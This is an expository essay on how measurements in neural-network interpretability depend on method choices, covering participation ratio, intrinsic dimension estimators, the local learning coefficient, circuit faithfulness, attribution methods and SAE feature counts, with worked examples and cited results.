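The participation ratio is a quick estimate of how many directions a layer's activations fill. A researcher collects activations for many inputs and computes their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The matrix's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary without correlation, and each eigenvalue vᵢ is the variance along one of them. The participation ratio is

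PR = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the participation ratio (PR) equals k. If one direction has nearly all the variance, PR is close to 1.

Suppose there are 100 directions, one with a variance of 99 and the other 99 with a variance of 1 each. The variances add up to 198 and their squares to 9,900, so PR is 198² / 9,900, or about 4, even though half the variance lies outside the largest direction. If each direction is one of the layer's coordinates, dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation makes all the variances 1 and raises PR to 100. This rescaling, called standardising, neither adds nor removes information.

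Standardising gives 100 only because the coordinates are uncorrelated. Two coordinates that are always equal have a PR of 1 before and after standardising. The standardised PR also depends on the choice of axes. Two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 99 and 1 have a PR of 1.02, which standardising raises to 2. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, PR is still 1.02, but both coordinates have a variance of 50, so standardising divides them by the same number and leaves PR unchanged. The next layer's weights could undo the rotation, so a network could give the same outputs in both cases.

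In real language models, the difference can be enormous. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, reports these values for activations at tokens inside the text of a request:

| Model | Raw PR | Standardised PR | Variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 43 | 94 | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 89 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 39 | 59% |

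OLMo's raw activations fill almost thirty times as many dimensions as Llama's, but after standardising they fill about 6% more. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the low raw values to a few coordinates with extremely large activations, which many language models have. The largest of these coordinates can't fully explain Llama's low value, because it has only a third of the variance, while the top direction must have at least 1/PR, which is two thirds for Llama. Other coordinates must therefore vary together with the largest one.

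Standardising has a much smaller effect at the last token before the model's answer, where these outliers are absent. There it raises PR from 8.6 to 13.5 for Qwen, from 10.3 to 14.2 for Llama and from 14.7 to 20.3 for OLMo. PR also depends on which tokens are used. In a sample of 240 texts, Llama had the highest raw PR of the three models at the last token of the request (97.3) and the lowest when Reblitz-Richardson used the mean over the request's tokens (26.7). These figures come from a single author's research programme, and nobody has replicated them yet.

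Reblitz-Richardson recommends standardising as part of a wider calibration protocol, because outliers make unrelated directions look alike. The raw figures are also valid, but standardising changes the covariance matrix from which the participation ratio (PR) is computed. The raw value describes how concentrated the variance is, and the standardised value describes how strongly the coordinates are correlated. Neither is the model's true dimension, because PR is defined only by its formula and the preprocessing.

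### Dimension from nearest neighbours

Intrinsic dimension is defined independently of the estimators used to measure it. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) considers data on a manifold, which is a smooth shape such as a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the neighbourhood of any point on it. Other mathematical definitions of dimension, including some developed for fractals, give the same value on manifolds. Bending or stretching a manifold doesn't change its dimension. So if two estimators give different dimensions for the same manifold, at least one is wrong.

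One of the most common estimators for neural networks is TwoNN, short for two nearest neighbours. For each data point, it takes the distance r₁ to the nearest other point and the distance r₂ to the second nearest. Suppose that the points around it are scattered evenly at random in d dimensions. Then the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d, so for any t above 1, the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/t is 1/tᵈ. This is also the chance that the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds t. The value of d that makes the observed ratios most likely is

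d̂ = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

where N is the number of points and the sum runs over all of them. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, describe TwoNN as the simplest case of a maximum-likelihood estimator that uses the distances to k neighbours.

The median ratio falls quickly as the dimension grows, from 2 in one dimension to 1.07 in ten and 1.01 in seventy, so in high dimensions small distortions of the distances cause large errors in d̂. One distortion is almost unavoidable, because even the nearest of a few thousand points in a high-dimensional shape is usually far away, and the assumption that points are evenly scattered fails over such distances.

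Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, tested ten estimators on 24 artificial manifolds of known dimension, with 2,500 random points on each. These are the average estimates from five of them on a family of four manifolds:

| True dimension | Correlation dimension | Maximum likelihood | TwoNN | DANCo | Local PCA |
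|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| 17 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 14.2 | 17.1 | 18.0 |
| 24 | 16.2 | 17.2 | 18.8 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| 70 | 31.8 | 35.7 | 40.2 | 70.6 | 71.0 |

On the manifold with 70 dimensions, the ten estimates ranged from 31.8 to 71.0. Six were between 31.8 and 40.2, three were within one dimension of the true value, and the other, 57.1, came from an estimator that failed in 19 of its 20 runs. Since the true dimension was the same for every estimator, the spread comes entirely from the estimators. Researchers who measure a network's activations get a similar set of estimates but don't know the true dimension.

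Researchers can't simply pick the estimator that did best on this family. Local PCA, which counts the directions with substantial variance in small neighbourhoods, was almost right on it. But local PCA gave a nine-dimensional paraboloid a dimension of 1.0, and it had the largest average error of the ten estimators across all 24 manifolds (49.8%). DANCo, which compares the distances and angles between neighbouring points with those in simulated balls of every candidate dimension, had the smallest (6.3%). Yet on a 12-dimensional manifold, DANCo's estimate of 17.3 was less accurate than TwoNN's 13.3.

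DANCo also fails when some inputs produce much larger activations than others, which is common in neural networks. Huang and colleagues drew points from a 70-dimensional Gaussian and multiplied each by a random amplitude. This doesn't change the dimension, but DANCo's estimate fell from 71.9 to 22.8 at a level of variation typical of photographs. Dividing the amplitudes out restored it to 71.9. The estimate fell because the average angle between neighbours shifted. A version of DANCo that ignores this shift gave 66.7 on the data with unequal amplitudes.

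They then applied both treatments of the angle to four image classifiers, using a variant of DANCo that relies on more distant neighbours. At the layer where the estimates peaked, counting the shift gave dimensions of 17 to 37, depending on the network, and ignoring it gave 115 to 248. The experiment with known amplitudes is a reason to prefer ignoring the shift, but nobody knows the true dimension of these activations.

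TwoNN can fail even on a very simple shape if the points aren't random. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed points at equal intervals along a helix, which is one-dimensional. Almost every point's two nearest neighbours are then at the same distance, so r₂/r₁ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the estimate goes to infinity. They instead use an estimator based on Costa and Hero (2006), which connects all the points by the shortest possible network of lines, called a minimum spanning tree. For n random points in d dimensions, the tree's length grows in proportion to nᵐ, where m = (d − 1)/d. Measuring m by varying n therefore gives the dimension, d = 1/(1 − m). Adding points to a helix hardly lengthens the tree, so m is close to 0 and the estimate is close to 1.

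### The rise and fall across layers

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues used TwoNN to compare the layers of image classifiers. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, and networks with a lower estimate in the last hidden layer tended to classify new images more accurately. Other researchers found similar curves in many architectures, including language models, and often interpreted them as a sign that the network was forming abstractions. They knew that TwoNN underestimates high dimensions, but if it did so consistently, the shape of the curve would still be informative.

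Schulte and Rügamer prove that the bias can't be consistent. They define dimension locally: it is d at a point if the share of the data within distance r of that point shrinks like rᵈ as r goes to zero. Nearly all the operations in a neural network are Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant L, no two points end up more than L times as far apart as they were. Everything within r of a point therefore ends up within L·r of the point's new position. This new neighbourhood contains at least as much of the data as the old one, so the share can't shrink faster than before, and the dimension can't rise.

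The true dimension can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, but the estimates rise. To check whether this came from mixing different kinds of images, each with its own dimension, Schulte and Rügamer repeated the measurement on one category at a time, and the estimates still rose. They suggest that any new estimator should at least produce estimates that don't rise across layers.

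For language models, they conclude that the activations in every layer have dimension zero under the exact definition. A model's vocabulary is finite, so its possible inputs form a list, and so do the activations it can produce. A list of separate points has dimension zero. This definition doesn't depend on the choice of estimator, but it can't distinguish one language model from another, just as a perfect probe can't distinguish networks because it returns the same mutual information for all of them.

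Schulte and Rügamer then investigated what the estimates do track, using 10,000 prompts and the language models Llama, Mistral and Pythia. In the early layers, the distances from a point to its near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1. For example, neighbours at distances of 1 and 2 add 0.69 to the sum of logarithms in TwoNN's formula, which corresponds to a dimension of 1.4. If both move 8 units further away, they add only 0.11, which corresponds to a dimension of 9.5.

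The number of coordinates can't explain why the estimated dimension changes across layers, because it is 4,096 in every layer of these models. The average angle between activations hardly changed either. The entropy of the eigenvalues was the best match, rising and falling with the estimated dimension in both language and image models. This entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, and it is high when many directions share the variance. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates reflect how the variance spreads over linear directions, which the participation ratio, 1/Σ pᵢ², also measures. Their evidence is that the curves look similar, and they leave a formal explanation to later work.

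The rising estimates may still reflect a real change in the activations. The theorem is about distances that go to zero, while an estimator has only the distances between sampled points. If a thousand points lie on a strip ten metres long and a millimetre wide, each point's nearest neighbours lie along the strip, so TwoNN returns about 1. If a layer then stretches the strip to a width of ten metres, TwoNN returns about 2, although the strip always had two dimensions. The estimate rises because the layer has enlarged differences that were previously too small to affect the neighbours. However, with enough extra points on the narrow strip, TwoNN would have returned about 2 from the start, so the estimate depends on the sample size as well as the model.

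Mordacq and colleagues compared 33 image models trained without labels. The lower a model's spanning-tree estimate of dimension, the better a linear probe tended to classify images from its activations, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. A researcher can use that correlation to choose a promising model without labels, but it doesn't show that the estimate is the true dimension.

### The local learning coefficient

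The local learning coefficient λ is the exponent that governs how fast the volume of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks as the permitted excess loss falls. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) also interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify good enough parameters each time the permitted excess loss is halved. In a model with d parameters and no degeneracy, λ is d/2, and degeneracy makes it smaller.

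The definition involves more than the function the network computes, although it doesn't depend on an estimation method. The loss depends on the data, and the volume depends on how the architecture maps parameters to functions. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single parameter w and outputs w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 where the model computes the simple function and 1/16 where it computes the table, so the table is the simpler solution by this measure.

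Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues instead let the parameters wander around the trained setting w* and record how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss while wandering − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of training examples, and β, the inverse temperature, is 1/ln n. The wandering follows a chain of small random steps:

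w → w − (s/2) · [nβ · (gradient of the loss) + γ(w − w*)] + noise of variance s

The gradient moves the parameters towards lower loss, the term with γ pulls them back towards w*, and the noise moves them randomly. The user has to set the step size s, the localisation strength γ, the temperature, the chain length, the number of early steps to discard, and the size of the small batch of examples used to compute each gradient.

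A model with one parameter and a loss of w² shows what these settings do. Its true coefficient is 0.5. With n = 1,000, nβ is about 145, and we can calculate the expected readings exactly if the gradient uses all the data:

| Settings | Expected reading |
|---|---|
| s = 0.0001, γ = 0, long chain | 0.50 |
| s = 0.0001, γ = 0, loss read after 20 steps | 0.22 |
| s = 0.01, γ = 0, long chain | 1.81 |
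| s = 0.014, γ = 0, long chain | grows without limit |
| s = 0.0001, γ = 1,000, long chain | 0.12 |

A short chain gives too low a reading because it starts at the minimum and hasn't yet reached typical values. Steps that are too large overshoot the minimum. At first this only inflates the reading, which is 1/(2 − s·nβ) for a long chain with γ = 0, but the chain diverges once s·nβ reaches 2. A large γ keeps the parameters so close to w* that the loss barely rises.

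Lau and colleagues report the same failures in practice. Chains with too large a step size can "blow up" and return an error value instead of a number. Estimates can also be negative if the chain moves into a region with a lower loss than its starting point. Smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull towards w* can prevent this, but smaller steps and shorter chains risk exploring too little, and a stronger pull can hide the shape of the loss. To detect numerical errors, Lau and colleagues calculate how often a stricter sampling method would accept the chain's steps, and they recommend a rate of 0.90 to 0.95. They advise increasing the step size when the rate is lower, which looks like a mistake, since they also say that large steps cause the errors.

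### The check on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are a demanding test of the estimator. They multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinear steps in between. Each network can compute only what a single matrix could, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so its parameters are highly degenerate. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, generated random deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and found that the estimates closely matched the formula.

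Furman and Lau accept that the estimator's accuracy on nonlinear networks remains unproven, because nobody has calculated the true coefficients for those networks. Even in their test, they had to choose different settings for different network sizes, because large networks need smaller steps and longer chains. Lau and colleagues say their advice on settings comes largely from experience with deep linear networks, so the estimator did well on the kind of network they had learned to tune it for. Furman and Lau also compared the estimator with a slower method that uses all the data at every step, and the two agreed almost exactly on a small nonlinear network. But both methods used the same temperature and step size, so the agreement mainly shows that using small batches barely changes the estimate.

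Without a true value to compare against, researchers have to judge the settings by the readings themselves. Lau and colleagues lengthen the chain until the loss stops rising and use only the flat part. They warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. We can extend this idea to the other settings by trying a range of values and choosing a region where the reading hardly changes. This would rule out most of the bad settings in the one-parameter example, but a stable reading can still be wrong.

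Suppose model A has two parameters and a loss of w₁² + 0.0001w₂², while model B has a loss of w₁² + w₂⁴. Their true coefficients are 1 and 0.75, so B is simpler. With 1,000 examples and γ = 1, a perfect sampler would return 0.51 for A and 0.74 for B, making A look simpler. This happens because the pull towards w* keeps w₂ so small that A's shallow slope in that direction adds almost nothing to the loss. Raising γ to 10 only lowers A's estimate to 0.48, so someone checking for a plateau between 1 and 10 would find one at about half the true value. With ten million examples and γ = 1, both estimates would be correct.

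This matters because most applications rely on comparisons. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with various learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (a setting that carries part of each update over to the next). The training loss fell to zero in most runs and so couldn't distinguish the resulting models, but the estimated coefficient was lower for those that did better on new images. Lau and colleagues say they can't calibrate these values and rely on differences between models measured in the same context. That is sensible, but as the example shows, using the same settings doesn't guarantee the same bias. The pattern was consistent across three ways of changing the training, which is better evidence than any single comparison.

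### Sharpness and reparametrisation

Sharpness, an older measure of complexity, has a problem that better estimation can't solve. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters, and researchers have often treated flat minima as simple solutions. As Furman and Lau recount, Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that some sharpness measures change when we rewrite the parameters without changing the function.

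In a network built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, dividing a unit's incoming weights by a positive number α and multiplying its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, let the output be w₂ · max(0, w₁x), and let the loss be (w₁w₂ − 1)², the squared error when the correct output for x = 1 is 1. The parameters (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) compute the same function and both have zero loss, but the largest curvature of the loss, 2(w₁² + w₂²), is 4 for the first and about 200 for the second. Increasing α further can make the measured sharpness as large as we like without changing the function.

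The learning coefficient is 1/2 at both settings, because the loss rises quadratically in one direction and stays at zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Rescaling changes the width of the valley but not the exponent. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth and reversible change of parameters leaves the coefficient unchanged, so by this test the coefficient, unlike sharpness, is a property of the model rather than of how it is parameterized.

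The estimate doesn't automatically have this property. In the example, the largest stable step is fifty times smaller at (0.1, 10) than at (1, 1), so a step size that works for one version of the network can make the chain diverge for the other. Furman and Lau rescaled the layers of small ReLU networks over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimated coefficient stayed the same within statistical error. They adjusted each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling, which they could do because they had chosen α themselves. In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the right adjustment in advance, so the sampler has to estimate it as it runs.

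## Circuit size and feature counts under different methods

Circuit size is the number of components that a behaviour needs. Unlike the local learning coefficient, it has no exact definition that would make an estimate right or wrong. Before counting, a researcher has to choose what qualifies as a component, what to do with the rest of the network, and how much of the behaviour the circuit must preserve. If reasonable choices give very different counts, then a count of 200 components depends on those choices as well as on the model.

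### Finding and scoring a circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of naming the recipient in a sentence, such as Anna when Ben gives her the key. Wang and colleagues (2023) found it by hand in GPT-2, an early language model. Each attention head can read the outputs of all earlier heads, so we can draw the model as a graph of components (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). Wang and colleagues patched these connections one at a time and kept those that mattered for the task.

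Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe how Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit. They ran GPT-2 on IOI prompts and replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar prompts. These other prompts had three different names, so no name appeared twice and there was no right answer. The score compares logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token:

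faithfulness = 100 × (logit of right name − logit of wrong name, circuit only) / (the same difference, full model)

The circuit Wang and colleagues found scored 87%. Its size reflected a choice they made before the search. They reasoned that the task only involves moving information between tokens, which is what attention does, so they counted only attention heads as nodes and treated MLPs as part of the connections. This excluded MLPs from the count, however much they contributed.

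### How the score moves with the ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation, including the type of component, the replacement value and the token positions. They compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same choices. They then tested the same IOI circuit in different ways.

| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
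| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular tokens, so ablating all other connections is the test that best matches their hypothesis. Under this test the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. The test must therefore have removed something that weakened the full model's preference for the right name.

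The last row of the table involves a different way of averaging, with no change to the network. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. The averages are 2.5 and 2.25, which gives a faithfulness of 90%. The percentages for the two prompts are 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. If the full model's logit difference on a prompt is barely above zero, the percentage can be enormous, which probably explains why Miller and colleagues saw a few values in the tens of thousands. Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely between prompts. The circuit matched the model on average partly because high scores on some prompts offset low scores on others.

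A circuit for recalling which sport a player is known for shows why the replacement value matters. Replacing all the model's activations with averages reduces its accuracy to about a third, which is chance level for a choice between three sports. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about another player reduces accuracy to 0%, because that player always has a different sport and the new activations carry the wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% when tested with this second method. Miller and colleagues add that the circuit's discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have found every component involved, so this result doesn't refute them.

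### Two correct sizes for one program

The choice of ablation can also change which components belong in the circuit. Suppose component A always outputs 5, component B outputs x, and the network adds them. If we set A to zero, the output is wrong by 5, so the circuit must include both components. If we replace A with its average, which is also 5, the output doesn't change, so the circuit only has to include B.

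Miller and colleagues found the same thing in a small transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries information that the program uses only to tell positions apart. This information is the same at a given position in every input, so patching in the value from another input preserves it, while setting the connection to zero destroys it.

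The paper that introduced ACDC, an automatic search that removes connections one by one, counted this connection as part of the true circuit. Three automatic methods failed to recover that circuit fully. All three used patches from other inputs, under which the connection makes no difference. When Miller and colleagues left the connection out of the true circuit and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

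They conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. Setting components to zero tests for everything the model needs to answer, including the mechanism that determines that a name should come next. Replacing them with averages over similar prompts leaves that mechanism in place and tests only how the model picks the name. This seems right for the choice of replacement value, but it doesn't justify every difference in the table. An average over a handful of prompts probably still reflects the particular names in them, and using more prompts reduces this error without changing the task being tested.

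### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task fixed. Each prompt had five words, then a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model had to repeat the sixth. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a control with words sampled in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples per condition for each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

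Circuits for rarer words were systematically larger, but the evidence suggests that copying rare words doesn't take a more complex computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that connections unique to one frequency band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In the four larger models, the core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Patching activations between bands also indicated that the representations were interchangeable. Even within one band, repeated searches returned different circuits that did the same job.

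As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. The same tests detected the difference in these models. In the copying experiment, however, the tests could have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and they didn't cover differences between token positions or within a component.

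Circuit sizes were also hard to compare between models. These are the sizes for one control sample from each, calculated from the percentages of connections that ACDC kept:

| Pythia model | Connections in the model | Removal threshold | Connections kept | Divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 1,324 | 0.0016 | about 440 (32.9%) | 0.24 |
| 160 million | 11,467 | 0.0006 | about 1,400 (12.2%) | 0.28 |
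| 410 million | 80,581 | 0.00025 | about 3,500 (4.3%) | 0.29 |
| 1 billion | 10,009 | 0.0016 | about 940 (9.4%) | 0.48 |
| 1.4 billion | 80,581 | 0.0006 | about 2,100 (2.6%) | 0.50 |

The circuit in the 1-billion-parameter model has about a quarter as many connections as the one in the 410-million-parameter model, but it makes up more than twice as large a share of its network. The larger model has fewer layers and heads, so it had fewer connections to begin with. Its threshold was also six times as high, and its circuit's output differs more from the full model's.

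Bayat Makou and colleagues tried thresholds about 2.5 times apart, and moving one step up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two or three. The circuit grew steadily as the threshold fell, so any single size depends on the threshold chosen. If connections divided cleanly into those that matter and those that don't, the size would hardly change over some range of thresholds. The main finding was much more stable, since the same change of threshold altered the measure of transfer between bands by at most 5.5 percentage points.

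This study also supports Miller and colleagues' warning about nodes and edges, but the effect was reversed. Keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only the connections ACDC selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, whereas on the IOI circuit the test on connections gave the higher score. There is no general correction for converting one kind of score into the other, because the tasks and circuits differ and accuracy can't exceed 100% while a logit difference can.

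### Neurons and SAE features

Heads and whole MLPs are large components, so researchers who wanted a finer description mostly turned to SAEs. They believed that single neurons respond to too many unrelated things and that models spread concepts over many neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier studies' measurement methods had made neurons look worse than they were.

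Arora and colleagues mainly tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". They gave every component an attribution score on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in grammatical number, kept the highest-scoring components as the circuit, and replaced the rest with their averages. They tested each circuit on 40 new pairs. They also measured completeness by ablating the circuit itself, which should destroy the behaviour if the circuit isn't missing anything important.

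Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP's output, which the MLP computes by multiplying its neurons' activations by a matrix. This multiplication mixes the neurons together. If a single neuron controls a behaviour and the matrix spreads its effect over 4,096 output coordinates, the circuit has one component when we count neurons but may have thousands when we count coordinates.

Switching from output coordinates to neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller. At this stage Arora and colleagues were using integrated gradients to score components. For a component v, this method calculates

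score(v) = (v on the sentence − v on its counterpart) × average gradient

where the gradient says how strongly the model's preference for the right verb responds to v, and the average runs over several values between the two. Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features.

Arora and colleagues then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which multiplies the same difference by a single gradient, calculated by treating the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the remaining gap to SAE features closed. Most of the reduction therefore came from the choice of component, and a smaller part from the attribution method. The split isn't exact, because RelP also improved the circuits made of output coordinates. The pattern also held with two Gemma 2 models, and when they found the circuits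 without the paired sentences.

The figure of 200 includes a neuron once for every token at which it matters. In a circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears at the subject, the following preposition and the last noun. A count of distinct neurons would be lower. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, and Arora and colleagues included the leftover error as a component of an SAE circuit if its score was high enough. A circuit with few features can therefore also include an error term that nobody can interpret.

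They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron made the model name the state instead of the capital. One neuron can therefore control this behaviour, but the behaviour may still depend on others.

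### When the attribution method changes the circuit

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared RelP with EAP-IG, a method based on integrated gradients, on six tasks and five models. They chose the circuit size themselves, taking the top 10% of components for each example. A task's circuit consisted of the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the task's examples.

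The overlap between two circuits here is the number of components in both divided by the number in either. For the same task and model, circuits from the two methods overlapped by 0.23 when the components were heads and MLPs, and by 0.16 when they were neurons. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, with heads and MLPs as the components. On this measure, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

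Li and Subramani also asked whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that the same components recur across examples, and whether it is specific to its task. To test specificity, they compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| | Heads and MLPs: EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs: RelP | Neurons: EAP-IG | Neurons: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
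| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

With both attribution methods, circuits of heads and MLPs recur across examples but aren't specific to their task, while neuron circuits are specific but rarely recur. Li and Subramani got their main figures by setting activations to zero, and their conclusions held when they used averages instead. The circuits themselves, however, change with the attribution method and the type of ablation.

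The low consistency of neuron circuits may be compatible with the result from Arora and colleagues, whose 200 neurons worked on new sentences. The top 10% of neurons in these models is between 23,000 and 35,000 neurons, over a hundred times as many. About 4% of that is roughly a thousand neurons per example, and ablating the recurring neurons usually did more harm than ablating a random set of the same size. The circuits may therefore consist of a small stable core and many other neurons that enter the top 10% on one example and drop out on the next. Arora and colleagues also used very uniform sentences, which makes recurrence more likely.

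This lack of specificity makes overlap between circuits harder to interpret. Li and Subramani cite Merullo and colleagues (2024), who found that a task about coloured objects reused 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit. Such overlap could mean that the two tasks share an algorithm, or that the shared components are necessary for almost anything the model does. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. In the Gemma 2 models, MLPs made up over 90% of EAP-IG's circuits. Wang and colleagues' counting method would have excluded all of these MLPs.

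### A benchmark that rewards random orderings

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark avoids choosing a single circuit size by scoring each method across a range of sizes. Each method ranks a model's components. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then the top 0.2%, and so on up to 100%, and plots faithfulness against the share kept. A method's main score is the area under this curve.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a random ranking scores about 0.25. Faithfulness is still close to 0 with half the components chosen at random, and it is 1 by definition with all of them. The benchmark joins these two points with a straight line, and the area under it is 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25.

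The score also has no upper limit, because faithfulness can exceed 1. A method whose circuits matched the full model at every size would score about 1. The method in *Matryoshka Attribution* scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, and the runner-up scored 1.95. These circuits must often favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. Such scores may be useful for finding components that promote an answer, but they don't show that a circuit closely matches the model.

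A second score in the benchmark measures the area between the curve and 1, so that overshooting counts as an error. A perfect method gets 0, and by the calculation above a random ranking should get 0.75. Arora, Wu and colleagues report that in tests on Llama 3.1, random rankings averaged 0.74, while RelP and the best older method both averaged 0.08.

*Matryoshka Attribution* proposes a different correction, called compactness. This metric measures how often the circuit still prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Circuits with more than half of the components account for half of the original score, but only a tenth on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%. The paper's new method had the highest area score for every type of component, but integrated gradients sometimes did slightly better on compactness. The ranking of methods therefore depends on how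 the benchmark weights large and small circuits.

### How many features a model has

A count of SAE features depends even more directly on the researcher, who chooses the dictionary size. No size is guaranteed to reveal the model's own features, and a larger dictionary can do more than add unused entries, as a small example shows.

Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes as six orthogonal unit vectors. Every input has one colour and one shape, so its activation is the sum of two of these vectors. An SAE dictionary with six entries can have one for each colour and shape. Each input then uses two entries with a weight of 1, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, such as "red circle". Each input then uses one entry with a weight of √2, and the penalty is 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly,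 so when there is room for nine entries, training favours the combinations. The SAE would then have nine features, although we built the layer from six.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that some features of larger real SAEs captured information that smaller ones had missed. Other features could be broken down further. For instance, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. A larger dictionary can therefore add information but also merge things that a smaller one keeps apart, and there is no obvious size at which to stop.

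The number of features a behaviour uses may be more stable. When Arora, Wu and colleagues compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 entries on Gemma 2 2B, the subject–verb agreement circuits hardly changed in size. This is only one model and one simple task, but it suggests that circuits don't always grow when the dictionary is four times larger.

In Li and Subramani's preliminary test on the same model, SAE features also didn't combine the strengths of the other components. Circuits of features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

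### Several circuits that fit equally well

More than one circuit may pass the test even when the ablation, the components and the threshold are all fixed. Suppose three components each compute the same bit x, and the output is the largest of the three. If we set ablated components to zero, keeping any one component is enough to give the right output. So is keeping any pair or all three, which makes seven faithful circuits. With n copies there are 2ⁿ − 1.

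In this network, the number of components the behaviour needs depends on how we count them. The smallest circuit that works has one component, but we have to remove three to break the behaviour, and removing any single component makes no difference. All of these results are true of the network under this ablation, but none of them identifies a unique circuit.

Real models have backups of this kind. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work in which later attention heads compensated when researchers ablated important ones, and Wang and colleagues also saw this in the IOI circuit. When a search removes connections one at a time, small differences between inputs can change which of several redundant routes it keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this is a likely reason they found many equivalent circuits.

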